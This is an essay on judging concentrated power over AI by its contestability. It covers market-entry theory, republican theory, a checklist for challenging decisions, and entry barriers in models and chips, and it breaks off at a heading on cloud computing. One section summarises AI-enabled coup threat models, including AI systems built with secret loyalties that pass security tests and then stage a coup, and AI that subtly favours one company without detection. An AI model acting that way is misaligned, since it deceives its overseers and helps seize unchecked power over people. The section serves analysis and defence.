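# Contestability as a test of concentrated power over AI

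## What does it mean for power over AI to be contestable?

Contestability is the degree to which people outside a position of power can effectively challenge its decisions or displace whoever holds it. In debates about artificial intelligence, it serves as a test of concentrated power. A few companies, officials or states may control the leading AI models, the chips and data centres that run them, the cloud services that rent out computing, or the rules for all of these, and the test is what everyone else can do about it. Economists had already developed one version of the idea to explain when a monopolist has to behave well, and political theorists had developed others to explain what keeps a government answerable to its citizens.

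Suppose a firm has built its product on a language model that runs on the developer's servers, and the developer closes the firm's account. In one version, the firm gets an automated message with no reasons and no address for a reply. In another, the message cites the rule the firm supposedly broke and attaches the evidence, and a reviewer who doesn't work for the developer has the authority to reopen the account and must decide within ten days. The developer is equally large in both versions and has the same power to close accounts, and it may have been right to close this one both times. But in the first version nobody can find out whether it was right, and the account stays closed even if the developer acted by mistake or out of spite.

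Power is concentrated in both versions, meaning that a few people, firms or states control consequential AI resources or decisions. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, are the standard example. That power is contestable only in the second version, and only to a degree, because the reviewer might be slow, timid or friendly with the company.

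Much of the research on "contestable AI" is about how a person can challenge a decision that an automated system made about them, such as a refusal of credit. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) surveys this work. Power over AI is a broader subject because it involves decisions that people and organisations make about the technology itself, such as who may use a model, who may buy the chips, where a data centre goes and what a safety rule requires. The procedural lessons from the research on automated decisions still apply to these.

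### The threat of entry

Baumol (1982) argued in *Contestable Markets* that a firm can have a whole market to itself and still have to behave as if it had competitors, provided that competitors could enter and leave freely. He had developed this claim in a book with John Panzar and Robert Willig. He was attacking economists' long-standing ranking of industries by number of sellers, which put monopoly at the bottom and perfect competition, with its many small firms, at the top.

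A contestable market must meet two strict conditions. The first is free entry, by which Baumol means that a newcomer has production methods as good as the incumbent's, buyers do not think its product is worse, and it can reasonably estimate its profit from the prices the incumbent charged before it entered. Free entry in this sense can still be expensive. The second condition is that exit costs nothing. A firm that leaves must be able to recover what it spent on entering, by selling its equipment or putting it to another use, with no loss beyond ordinary wear. This means there can be no sunk costs, the economists' term for money a firm cannot recover in this way.

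Under those conditions excess profit cannot last. Suppose an incumbent sells a quantity y at a price p, with total costs C(y) that include a normal return on capital. Its excess profit is π = py − C(y). If π is above zero, a newcomer can make the same quantity at the same cost and charge a slightly lower price, p − d. Customers switch to the newcomer, which earns an excess profit of π − dy. This is positive as long as d is smaller than π/y. For example, if the incumbent earns an excess profit of 100 on 50 units, the newcomer can cut the price by any amount less than 2 per unit and still earn an excess profit. When the incumbent cuts its own price in response, the newcomer sells its assets, leaves the market and keeps its gains. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. An incumbent is safe from it only if it earns no excess profit. It must also avoid waste, because a more efficient newcomer could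 undercut it and still make a profit.

The conclusion is weaker for a lone seller than for two or more. With two or more sellers, price has to settle at marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. If it were higher, a newcomer could take all of one seller's customers and a few of another's, and profit on the extra units. A newcomer facing a lone seller would have to find new buyers for those extra units, perhaps at a much lower price. Baumol therefore finds "some presumption, but no guarantee" that a contestable monopolist will choose the best prices compatible with covering its costs.

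He also says that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and offers the theory as a benchmark. Its conditions are easily broken. If an incumbent can cut its price on the day a rival opens, the rival has no chance to profit, and a rival that has to sink money in specialised equipment cannot leave without losing it. Airlines looked like a good candidate because a newcomer can lease aircraft and return them, but the American industry moved towards a few large carriers after deregulation. How close the markets for AI models, chips and cloud computing come to the benchmark is an empirical question. With other kinds of power, too, a potential rival can restrain the holder as long as the holder believes the rival could appear.

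### Opposition, domination and appeal

Political scientists reason about elections in a similar way. Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971) treats opposition as a measure of democracy. The more seriously opponents can challenge the people in office, the more contestable the regime. Cohen and Suzor (2024), who draw on Dahl in their work on technology companies, add in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the prospect of a challenge is a large part of what keeps office-holders responsive. A party that might lose the next election is in much the same position as Baumol's monopolist. But voters are worse placed than buyers in a contestable market, who can leave as soon as they are dissatisfied. Dissatisfied voters have to wait for the election and then be on the winning side, and until then the government's decisions still bind them.

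In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2025) notes that political scientists on the left and right define democracy only as a system of competitive elections, though the word acquired this meaning only in the mid-nineteenth century. The original Greek word described a system in which citizens have a good deal of equal power. In Pettit's own account, which starts from the idea of domination, democracy requires more than elections.

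Domination is the central worry of republican political theory (which is unrelated to the American party). According to *Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism* (2018), one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. On this view, a developer that can close any account at will dominates the customers who depend on it, even in a year when it closes none. Those customers have a reason to avoid displeasing it and to hesitate before criticising it. Interference is not objectionable in itself. If the developer could close accounts only under public rules, and customers could dispute a closure before someone impartial, a closure would interfere with them just as much, but the developer would dominate them far less.

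The reviewer is unconvinced that republican theory deals with "private" injustices any better than liberal theory, which understands freedom as the absence of interference. That doubt matters for AI because companies hold much of the power over it. But liberals have their own reasons to want appeals, including that companies make mistakes, so the contestability test does not depend on the theory of domination.

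Pettit set out the institutional side in two book chapters, *Republican Freedom and Contestatory Democratization* (1999) and *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000). *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) develops it further and argues that a government can make two kinds of error. It can overlook a policy that commonly accepted reasons would support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or adopt one that those reasons do not support, a false positive. Elections are good at preventing false negatives, because parties compete to find proposals that people will like. They are poor at preventing false positives, because a majority can vote its own interest over everybody else's, and insiders with office, connections or wealth can distort policy out of public view.

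To catch false positives, Pettit wants citizens to act as editors of the laws their representatives write. An editor has some control even over the articles she leaves alone, because she could have stopped them. She also has control over authors who tone down a draft because they know what she would reject, and she sometimes sends a piece back. Anticipating rejection restrains an author in the same way that the threat of entry restrains a firm in a contestable market.

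To make a challenge of this kind, the challenger must be able to argue, with some chance of success, that the decision is not supported by reasons the community shares. The courts, tribunals and ombudsmen (officials who investigate complaints) that hear the argument must be separate from the people who made the decision. Otherwise, Pettit says, they would not genuinely test it, and challengers would have no confidence in the result. He also wants safeguards in place beforehand so that challengers have less to do, including constitutional limits, consultation on proposals, and officials such as auditors and statisticians who work independently of politicians.

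One drawback of relying on courts and commissions to review power is that they are small groups of unelected people who also hold power. Pettit grants that his scheme is undemocratic if democracy means carrying out the people's collective will. He defends it by understanding democracy instead as government by reasons the public shares. Anyone who rejects that understanding will want the reviewers to be open to challenge too, and even those who accept it might.

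### Position and decisions

These traditions describe two kinds of contestability. Contestability of position means that a rival can realistically replace the firm, official or body that holds the power, while contestability of decisions means that the people affected can have a decision reviewed and changed while the holder stays in place. Baumol's entrants and Dahl's opposition parties contest the position, and Pettit's tribunals and ombudsmen are ways to contest decisions. Pettit (2024) makes a similar distinction in a lecture handout, where he lists devices for contesting proposals and decisions separately from "selectional" ones. Cohen and Suzor describe the difference as one between exit and voice, since a competitive market lets an unhappy customer leave and public contestability lets people object without leaving.

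A regime can leave a developer's position open to challenge but not its decisions, or the reverse. Imagine five developers that have equally good models and close accounts without giving reasons. A customer can switch developers the same day, and a developer that closes accounts too freely will lose business. Competition therefore leaves each developer's position open to challenge, but the customer can't challenge the decision to close the account, and nobody learns whether it was right. The customer may be able to accept that. But competition does nothing for people who were never customers, such as a person whose face appears in generated images or a town beside a new data centre, because they have no business to take elsewhere.

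Power can be contestable even when nobody competes for it. Pettit's example is an electoral commission, which has no rivals for office but must justify the boundaries it draws under strict guidelines that all political sides have accepted. The sole supplier of an AI service would be in a similar position if a tribunal could overturn its refusals. Its customers would be much safer than under a monopolist who answers to nobody. But they would still have no way to get rid of a supplier that obeyed every ruling but was slow, expensive, or taking the technology in a direction they disliked, because each appeal can challenge only one decision or rule.

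Each kind can support the other. A company that fears losing customers has a motive to run a fair appeals process, and a court that can review a dominant company's refusal to supply its competitors may preserve a rival's chance to compete.

### What outsiders need against an AI company

Cohen and Suzor, law scholars at Queensland University of Technology, apply the idea of contestability to the companies that build AI. These companies promise to serve the public interest, but people can cite the public interest to defend opposite positions on what a chatbot may say, which jobs it may do, and what part it may play in political persuasion. So it matters a great deal who can dispute a company's position, and Cohen and Suzor give three conditions for outsiders to be able to do so.

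Contestability depends partly on people's capability to organise. A person with a grievance about an AI system seldom has the money, time or expertise to pursue it, and may not know that thousands of others have the same complaint. Cohen and Suzor give the example of robodebt, an automated scheme through which the Australian government claimed back supposed welfare overpayments. The scheme's errors and illegality were exposed only after complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press coverage prompted by a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission. Cohen and Suzor find that most procedures for appealing against AI companies handle one individual's complaint at a time. Class actions are difficult because claimants may have to show concrete injury and need an existing legal duty to rely on. A wider right to sue therefore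 achieves little where no law limits what the company may do.

Robodebt is a favorable example for this argument, though, because its challengers faced a government department, which already answered to an ombudsman and a parliament. A private developer has no such overseers by default.

The next condition is separation of powers, both inside the company and around it. OpenAI is a cautionary example. In late 2023, the non-profit board that oversaw the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to resign, investors pressed for his return, and he came back, while most of the board's members left. The board had formal authority over the business and guarded its public mission, but employees and financial partners, most visibly Microsoft, could make it give way. Cohen and Suzor also fault the board. It could dismiss the chief executive without any formal pressure to explain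 itself, and it gave outsiders no clear and persuasive reasons, so the decision looked arbitrary. The general public had no part in this fierce contest over position.

One proposal is to have many partly independent bodies check one another. These could include auditors, red teams (specialists who attack a system to find its faults), ethics boards, government customers who write conditions into their contracts, and cooperatives that bargain over data on behalf of the people it came from. Such bodies need protection from dismissal. Google dismantled its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of the members, and Axon's ethics board resigned en masse after the company failed to consult it about taser-equipped drones for schools.

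Outsiders also need access to independent and alternative information. Since 2018, various platforms have kept public archives of the political advertisements they carry. Cohen and Suzor cite evidence that the contents of these archives influenced what journalists covered during elections. A company can therefore steer scrutiny by choosing what to disclose and in what format. As an alternative source, they point to Turkopticon, a website where people who do small paid tasks through Amazon's Mechanical Turk supply the information themselves by reviewing bad requests. Its organisers also campaign for better conditions.

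Some AI companies already consult the public. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for the "constitution" of its model Claude, Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI has funded research on democratic processes for governing AI. Cohen and Suzor see value in participation but think it falls short when the company runs it, because the company chooses who takes part, sets the agenda, and judges which recommendations are feasible. Participants may have to speak for absent people whose situation they do not know. Interviews with practitioners suggest that commercial laboratories tend to hold quick consultations on narrow points and seldom involve the public in deciding what problem a product should solve. Someone who thinks the consultation left out the main question has nowhere to take the complaint, and a published consensus may conceal that some people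 were not included.

This argument does not settle how much contestation is best. Cohen and Suzor accept that not every decision should be open to challenge by the same people or to the same degree, and they call their institutional proposals tentative. Their cases illustrate the three conditions, but nobody has yet compared companies that meet them with companies that do not.

### A checklist for decisions

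Taken together, this work suggests that a challenge to a decision needs seven things, though no single source presents the list in this form.

Several items resemble ideas in the research on automated decisions. Hirsbrunner and colleagues describe a model procedure from that research in which the affected person learns of the decision, learns that they can challenge it, gets an explanation, and has a way to start a review. They also cite a distinction by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban. A contestation rule spells out notice, deadlines and formalities in advance, while a contestation standard only establishes a right to contest and leaves the details to others. A standard may be worth very little if the company being challenged decides those details.

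Protection from retaliation is easier to forget. Cohen and Suzor mention Reddit's volunteer moderators, who closed their forums to outsiders to protest new charges for access to the site's programming interface. Reddit responded by removing moderators.

| Element | What it requires | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The people affected learn of the decision and of the way to challenge it | Nobody challenges a decision they have not heard of |
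| Reasons and evidence | The holder gives its grounds and the facts behind them, and outsiders can check both against other sources | Challengers have to guess what they are answering |
| Standing | Affected people and groups have a recognised right to bring a challenge | Those who bear the harm cannot get a hearing |
| Independent forum | A court, regulator, ombudsman or panel hears the challenge, and the holder neither appoints it at will nor can overrule it | The holder judges its own case |
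| Remedy | Success brings a reversal, a change of rule, compensation or an order to act | A challenger can win and change nothing |
| Timeliness | The ruling comes while it can still make a difference | The harm is complete before the ruling arrives |
| Protection from retaliation | The holder cannot punish challengers, witnesses or reviewers | People who depend on the holder keep quiet |

All of these come in degrees, and strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a generous remedy does not help someone who never hears of the decision. Deciding who has standing takes some judgement, because a right that anyone can use for any purpose invites bad-faith challenges. Cohen and Suzor would set objective criteria for who qualifies, rather than let the holder of power choose its challengers.

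Whether a review is timely depends on whether anyone can undo the decision. Later review, which happens after a decision takes effect, may be good enough for a closed account if it takes ten days. It doesn't help once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then copy and run. Only prior review is useful for a decision like that. It must finish before the decision takes effect, so it delays the power holder even when the decision is sound.

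The checklist covers only decisions. To judge whether a rival could take over the position, we need evidence about the cost of entry, the suppliers a newcomer would depend on, and how easily customers can switch.

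## Why judge concentration by contestability and not by the number of holders?

Counting holders is much quicker than filling in the checklist or finding out whether a rival could enter a market, both of which take a lot of evidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI safety, describes power as concentrating when fewer actors control AI capabilities. On that definition, an analyst can measure concentration by counting developers and finding each one's market share.

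### Counting the holders

The simplest measure of concentration is the number of developers, but it doesn't distinguish a market in which five firms have 20% each from one in which a single firm has 80% and four others have 5% each. The largest firm's market share does distinguish them, but it doesn't show how the other firms divide the rest. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) accounts for the size of every firm. According to ProMarket (2024), Herfindahl used it in 1950 to assess economic power in the American steel industry.

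To calculate the index, take each firm's percentage share of the market (usually its share of revenue), square it, and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000, while the lopsided market scores 80² + 4 × 5² = 6,500. A single firm with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Since n equal firms score 10,000/n, a score of 2,500 means a market is about as concentrated as one with four equal firms.

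American antitrust agencies use the index to decide which mergers to worry about. *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines classes a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. A market of six equal firms scores just below that line, and a market of five scores above it. The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30% of the market. A merger between firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because their contribution goes from a² + b² to (a + b)². If shares are hard to measure, the agencies may count the significant competitors instead.

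Companies can rebut the presumption. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes one defence, that the firm up for sale would otherwise collapse. Antitrust agencies therefore treat the index as good but not conclusive evidence of whether a merger would weaken competition. It suits that narrow question because two people with the same data and market definition will get the same number. It is a much worse guide to how much power somebody has to make decisions that nobody else can challenge.

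### Ten developers and one public body

Suppose hospitals in two countries depend on advanced AI models to read scans. In the first country, ten private developers each have 10% of the market. The index is 10 × 10² = 1,000, the bottom of the range that the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives for moderately concentrated markets. Two of the developers could merge without triggering the American presumption, because the index would rise by 200 to only 1,200 and the merged firm would have 20% of the market. Each developer can cut off a hospital at any time, and the hospital cannot appeal.

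In the second country one public body supplies every hospital, so the index is 10,000. The law requires the body to give written reasons before it cuts anyone off. Hospitals and patients' groups can challenge the decision in a court, which can suspend or overturn it. The body's mandate runs out every five years, and parliament then holds open hearings and decides whether to renew it or give the job to another organisation.

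| Element | Ten developers (HHI 1,000) | One public body (HHI 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The hospital finds out when the service stops | The body writes to the hospital beforehand |
| Reasons and evidence | The developer need not give any | The body gives written reasons, and the court can test them |
| Standing | Nobody has it | Hospitals and patients' groups have it |
| Independent forum | None | A court |
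| Remedy | None | The court can overturn the decision and restore the service |
| Timeliness | No ruling ever comes | The court can suspend the cut-off while it hears the case |
| Protection from retaliation | A developer can cut off a hospital for complaining | The court can stop a vindictive cut-off, but probably not slow technical support |

The second country is ten times as concentrated as the first according to the index. The checklist reverses the ranking, because the first country's developers fail on every element and the second country's public body does well on all but the last.

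The comparison is less one-sided for contestability of position, because a hospital in the first country has nine other suppliers. If switching is easy, the hospital might reasonably prefer that country, especially if the court in the second is slow. But switching is often hard. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a review of what concentration means for human rights in the European Union, points out that customers adapt their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one supplier. A hospital that has spent two years doing this effectively has one supplier, however many are in the market.

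The example shows that a low score on the index does not necessarily mean outsiders are safe. The index was not designed to measure whether a holder of power has to answer for its decisions, and no antitrust agency would use it to assess the public body.

Control over algorithmic sentencing in the United States is dispersed but hard to contest. Courts use several rival tools to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and each state decides for itself whether to adopt them. Yet Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, finds that defendants cannot inspect the algorithm, dispute its inputs or challenge its use except through an ordinary appeal. The developer of COMPAS, the most studied tool, keeps its method a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify that method. It let judges keep using COMPAS, but it required written warnings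 about the tool's limitations and barred judges from letting the score determine a sentence. The ruling changed the rules for everyone in the state, but defendants still can't find out whether their scores are right.

### Dependence without review

The case for judging power by its contestability starts from a worry about domination, where people depend on something that someone else controls without having to answer for it. Size is neither sufficient nor necessary for this kind of power. A large organisation may not have it, because a court can overrule the organisation's decisions. A company with 2% of a market adds only 4 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, but it can do great damage to a clinic that has no practical way to stop using its software.

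Marciniak argues that the risk to human rights is greatest when four conditions hold at once: the service is important for taking part in economic or social life, the provider is difficult to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review is available. The framework is meant to avoid treating corporate size as wrong in itself, and Marciniak grants that large firms can speed up innovation and provide reliable services.

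Of the four, only the difficulty of replacing the provider has much to do with the number of competitors, and even that connection is loose. Several AI models may run on the same company's cloud service or depend on the same chip supplier. Ten developers of equal size score 1,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index even if they all rent computers from one cloud company that could shut them all down. An analyst who counts holders therefore has to choose which layer of the industry to count, and the result may depend heavily on that choice.

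The checklist already covers opacity and the absence of review. The importance of the service is a useful addition, because a company that bans people from a novelty image generator without explanation might fail every element of the checklist, and it would hardly matter.

Spreading control over more organisations can make a decision harder to challenge. Marciniak describes workplaces where the relevant data, model documentation and technical expertise are split among several contractors. If a worker asks why the system marked her down, her employer may refer her to the software company, which may refer her to the model's developer. Marciniak would make the institution that deploys a system answerable for the whole service, which concentrates responsibility in one place.

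The framework comes from a review of existing research, and nobody has tested it. It also gives no way to judge how worried to be when only three of the four conditions hold. The framework identifies danger, but a company could meet all four conditions without breaking any law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but it does not make every private business decision open to challenge under it.

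### A holder who can abolish the court

If the public body in the second country grew so powerful that it could ignore the court, or get parliament to close it, the hospitals would lose nearly everything in the right-hand column of the table, and they would have no other supplier. Rose Hadshar (2025) similarly worries in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that people in authority who want more power might remove the safeguards others have set up once those safeguards become inconvenient.

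An independent forum is by definition one that the holder cannot overrule, so a court that the body could abolish does not count. Outsiders may not find out whether a court meets this definition until the body defies it, so it is better to look for evidence beforehand. Useful evidence includes whether the court has ever ruled against the body on something the body cared about and been obeyed, who pays the judges, who enforces their rulings, and whether other powerful groups would resist an attack on the court. OpenAI's board lacked that kind of support when it dismissed Sam Altman.

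The number of holders still matters because it affects who could resist a holder that defied a ruling. One of ten equal developers would have trouble defying a court if the government and the other nine developers supported the ruling. A body that controlled all of a country's advanced AI might not need anyone's support to do so. Dispersing power therefore helps protect the forum, and this protection matters more as the power at stake grows.

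Adding an overseer doesn't always make people safer, because overseers hold power too. Hadshar warns that stronger government control over AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to.

### Rights that people cannot afford to use

A country could get full marks on a checklist of formal rights even if nobody there could afford to exercise them. A low number of challenges is also hard to interpret. It might mean that the holder behaves well because it expects to lose in court, or that people have given up on challenging it.

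Marciniak thinks part of the answer is for people to act together. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a union of screenwriters, won an agreement that barred studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from requiring writers to use AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. In Spain, a law on delivery riders entitles workers' representatives to information about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions. Marciniak also wants governments to provide computing power for universities, regulators and civil society groups, so that they can test a company's claims without depending on the company.

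These measures help people who are organised or who have an institution on their side, and Marciniak concedes that European agreements on AI at work cover some sectors much better than others. An analyst should therefore ask who has brought a challenge, and with whose help. Counting holders doesn't avoid this problem, since ten suppliers are little use to someone who can't afford to switch.

The screenwriters won their terms after striking for nearly five months. The strike hurt the studios because they still needed people to write scripts, and workers whom AI could fully replace would not have had that leverage.

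### When nobody is left to refuse

Courts also depend on other people. A ruling against a president or a company takes effect because officials, soldiers, engineers and bank staff act on it, including some whose bosses don't want them to.

Anyone who has tried to seize a country has needed many people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into their systems, so that military robots pass security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the best capabilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to themselves,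 and use them to gain power until they are strong enough to stage a coup.

Hadshar's guide for 80,000 Hours extends the argument to slower changes. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Leaders of projects that large have to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, they would not need to. Governments currently have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because citizens work, pay taxes and can rebel. That reason would disappear if AI companies provided most of the revenue. Elections might continue but be too infrequent to affect much, and strikes and uprisings would be ineffective once machines did all the economic and military work.

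In a post introducing the guide, *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar describes the danger as a small group with "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else". This description includes both the small number of people and the lack of checks on their power.

One of her invented scenarios shows how a check could exist on paper and still fail. An American president proposes to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the computing power behind the country's AI systems. A council that directs the national AI effort responds with economic models that predict collapse if he goes ahead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The council's AI systems run on technology from one of the merging companies and subtly favour it, but the less advanced models available to others can't detect this. On the checklist, the weak point is evidence, because the president had no independent forecast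 to set against the council's.

Both works are speculative, and their extreme scenarios assume AI that can replace nearly everyone whose cooperation a ruler needs. Hadshar gives several reasons why power might stay dispersed. AI may turn out to be less capable than expected, competition may keep good models in many hands, and people with power today will fight to keep it. A would-be dictator might also fear that the AI systems would turn on him. But weaker versions of the argument assume much less. Each official replaced by a machine is one fewer person who could refuse an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it, so court rulings could lose some of their force long before anyone could stage a coup.

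Supporters of contestability can reply that new checks could replace the old ones. Hadshar suggests training AI systems to obey the law, auditing them for secret loyalties and protecting whistleblowers. She would give several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors, access to capabilities that are too dangerous to release widely. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

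This reply is only partly convincing. An AI system that refuses unlawful orders is a substitute for a reluctant soldier only if the person giving the orders cannot retrain it, so outsiders would need to be able to inspect and block changes to it. Giving several parties access and buying from several suppliers are also ways to disperse capability. For very powerful holders, then, the checklist needs a further question: who would enforce a ruling if the holder resisted, and could they do it without the holder's AI?

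### Other ways to judge power over AI

Dispersion of capability is the better criterion for an attempted seizure of power, because stopping one depends on whether anyone else is strong enough to resist. It is a poor criterion when the danger comes from having many holders. Hadshar notes that a sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to skimp on safety, and that catastrophic misuse of biological weapons would be much less likely if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. Whether such benefits could justify a single national project is a larger question. Judging by contestability at least avoids treating every additional holder as an improvement, because a court can restrain a laboratory without having dangerous models of its own.

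Legitimacy, as Rost defines it, requires those who govern to justify their decisions with reasons that the people bound by them could reasonably accept. This criterion is better than contestability for deciding whether someone should hold a power at all. An occupying army might set up a fair tribunal for curfew permits, and residents might win appeals there every week and have no reason to accept the occupation. But a good justification doesn't correct mistakes, so people who had excellent reasons to give an authority its power may still need a way to challenge it when it gets something wrong.

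Accountability is the closest rival to contestability. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, which requires that a competent body can see what a holder of power does, make it justify its conduct and impose consequences. Unlike contestability, accountability does not require the people affected to start the process. For example, the American Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a medical device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order a recall. It had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025. Rost rates the accountability of this system as strong, though that is one analyst's judgement. A regulator like this can catch harms that no individual would notice, such as software that misses slightly more tumours than it should. Accountability is less helpful when the overseer's interests differ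 from those of the people affected. A developer could be fully accountable to its shareholders or a minister without its users ever getting a hearing.

The most obvious criterion is the quality of outcomes, since people generally care more about being safe and well off than about winning appeals. It is the right test for a system in which people can contest decisions but the decisions are still disastrous. Hadshar considers three reasons things might go well even under extremely concentrated power: AI might make everyone rich, secure rulers would have less reason to repress people, and those in charge might be decent. She finds these arguments plausible enough to consider but not compelling.

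Good results today also don't show whether people could do anything if the results got worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) classes permanent disempowerment, in which humanity has lost its influence over the long-term future and has no realistic way to regain it, as an existential catastrophe even if people survive and prosper. Handing decisions to AI systems does not amount to this as long as people can still replace the systems or revise the arrangement. A measure of outcomes would rate two societies with the same standard of living equally, even if only one could still change course.

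## Can rivals displace the leaders in AI models, chips and cloud computing?

A society's ability to change course depends partly on whether anyone could replace the companies that now lead in AI. A chatbot runs on a model, the model runs in a data centre, often owned by a cloud company, and the data centre needs chips that very few firms can design or make. Baumol's theory assumes that a newcomer has equally good technology, can recover its money if it leaves, and has time to profit before the incumbent cuts its prices. How well these assumptions hold varies a good deal between models, cloud computing and chips.

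### Models

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. Since then, the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks, and the longest, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months.

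A secure monopolist would not lose first place so often. But the seven-week figure is for models rather than companies, so it can include cases where a company overtakes its own earlier model. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. This looks more like rivalry among a small group than a market anyone can enter.

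New companies do occasionally join the leaders. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it took the lead within three years. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, and by early 2025 it was running the largest known AI computing cluster. Both companies needed billions of dollars from investors. Entry can be expensive and still be free in Baumol's sense, but only if entrants can recover their money when they leave. Most of the money that goes into training a model is sunk, because the electricity and researchers' time can't be recovered and nobody will pay much for last year's model.

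Short leads make it harder for a newcomer to recover the cost of training a model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and its developer can charge a premium only while it is the best available. If that lead lasts seven weeks, the model would have to earn about $20 million a day above its running costs to recover the training cost. Real models keep earning after they lose the lead, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but an investor would still worry about it. Hit-and-run entry is hardly possible either, because training takes months and an incumbent can change its prices overnight.

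A newcomer can avoid much of the cost by starting from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its weights. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the recent pace, the lead changes two or three times in four months. The lag is longer for some skills, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

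Public benchmarks may also understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The data are patchy, and some of the private tests may have run the open models through outside providers that degraded their performance, which would exaggerate the gap.

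Many buyers can accept a model that is a few months behind the best. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the coding tasks that have driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. A company that builds on such a model always keeps its copy, but it gets the next one only if the developer chooses to publish it.

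### Chips and data centres

Nvidia sells most of the chips that train and run advanced models. Estimates from the mid-2020s commonly put its market share at 80% or more, which alone gives a score of at least 6,400 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Those estimates tended to leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Google and Amazon are also among the most successful entrants, and each could count on its own business as a very large customer for its chips.

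An independent newcomer to chip design has a harder time. It can hire a manufacturer, as Nvidia does, but nearly all the leading designers hire the same one, TSMC of Taiwan, and compete for space on its production lines. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Buyers are also hard to win over because programmers have been writing code for Nvidia's CUDA software since 2007, and some of that code would have to be rewritten for another chip.

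The scale of the data centres is another obstacle. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, identified xAI's Colossus as the largest AI cluster in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. They found that the cost and power demand of the leading cluster had been doubling every year. On that trend, matching the leader in the autumn of 2026 would take roughly $20 billion in hardware and 850 megawatts.

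If the venture failed, the owner could sell or rent out the chips, so the investment isn't entirely sunk. But chips lose value whenever a faster generation comes out, and a building designed around them has few other uses. The grid connection might be the easiest part to sell, because new ones can take years to get. For the same reason, a newcomer with plenty of money may still be unable to get power for its machines.

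Big customers also reserve capacity long in advance. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Such contracts give a cloud company the confidence to build, but they take future capacity off the market before a newcomer can bid for it.

Renting computers is the closest thing in AI to leasing an aircraft, because a new model developer can return the machines if it fails, unless it had to sign a long contract to get them. But its cloud provider may well be a competitor. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell their own AI products. Microsoft also has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

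### Cloud computing

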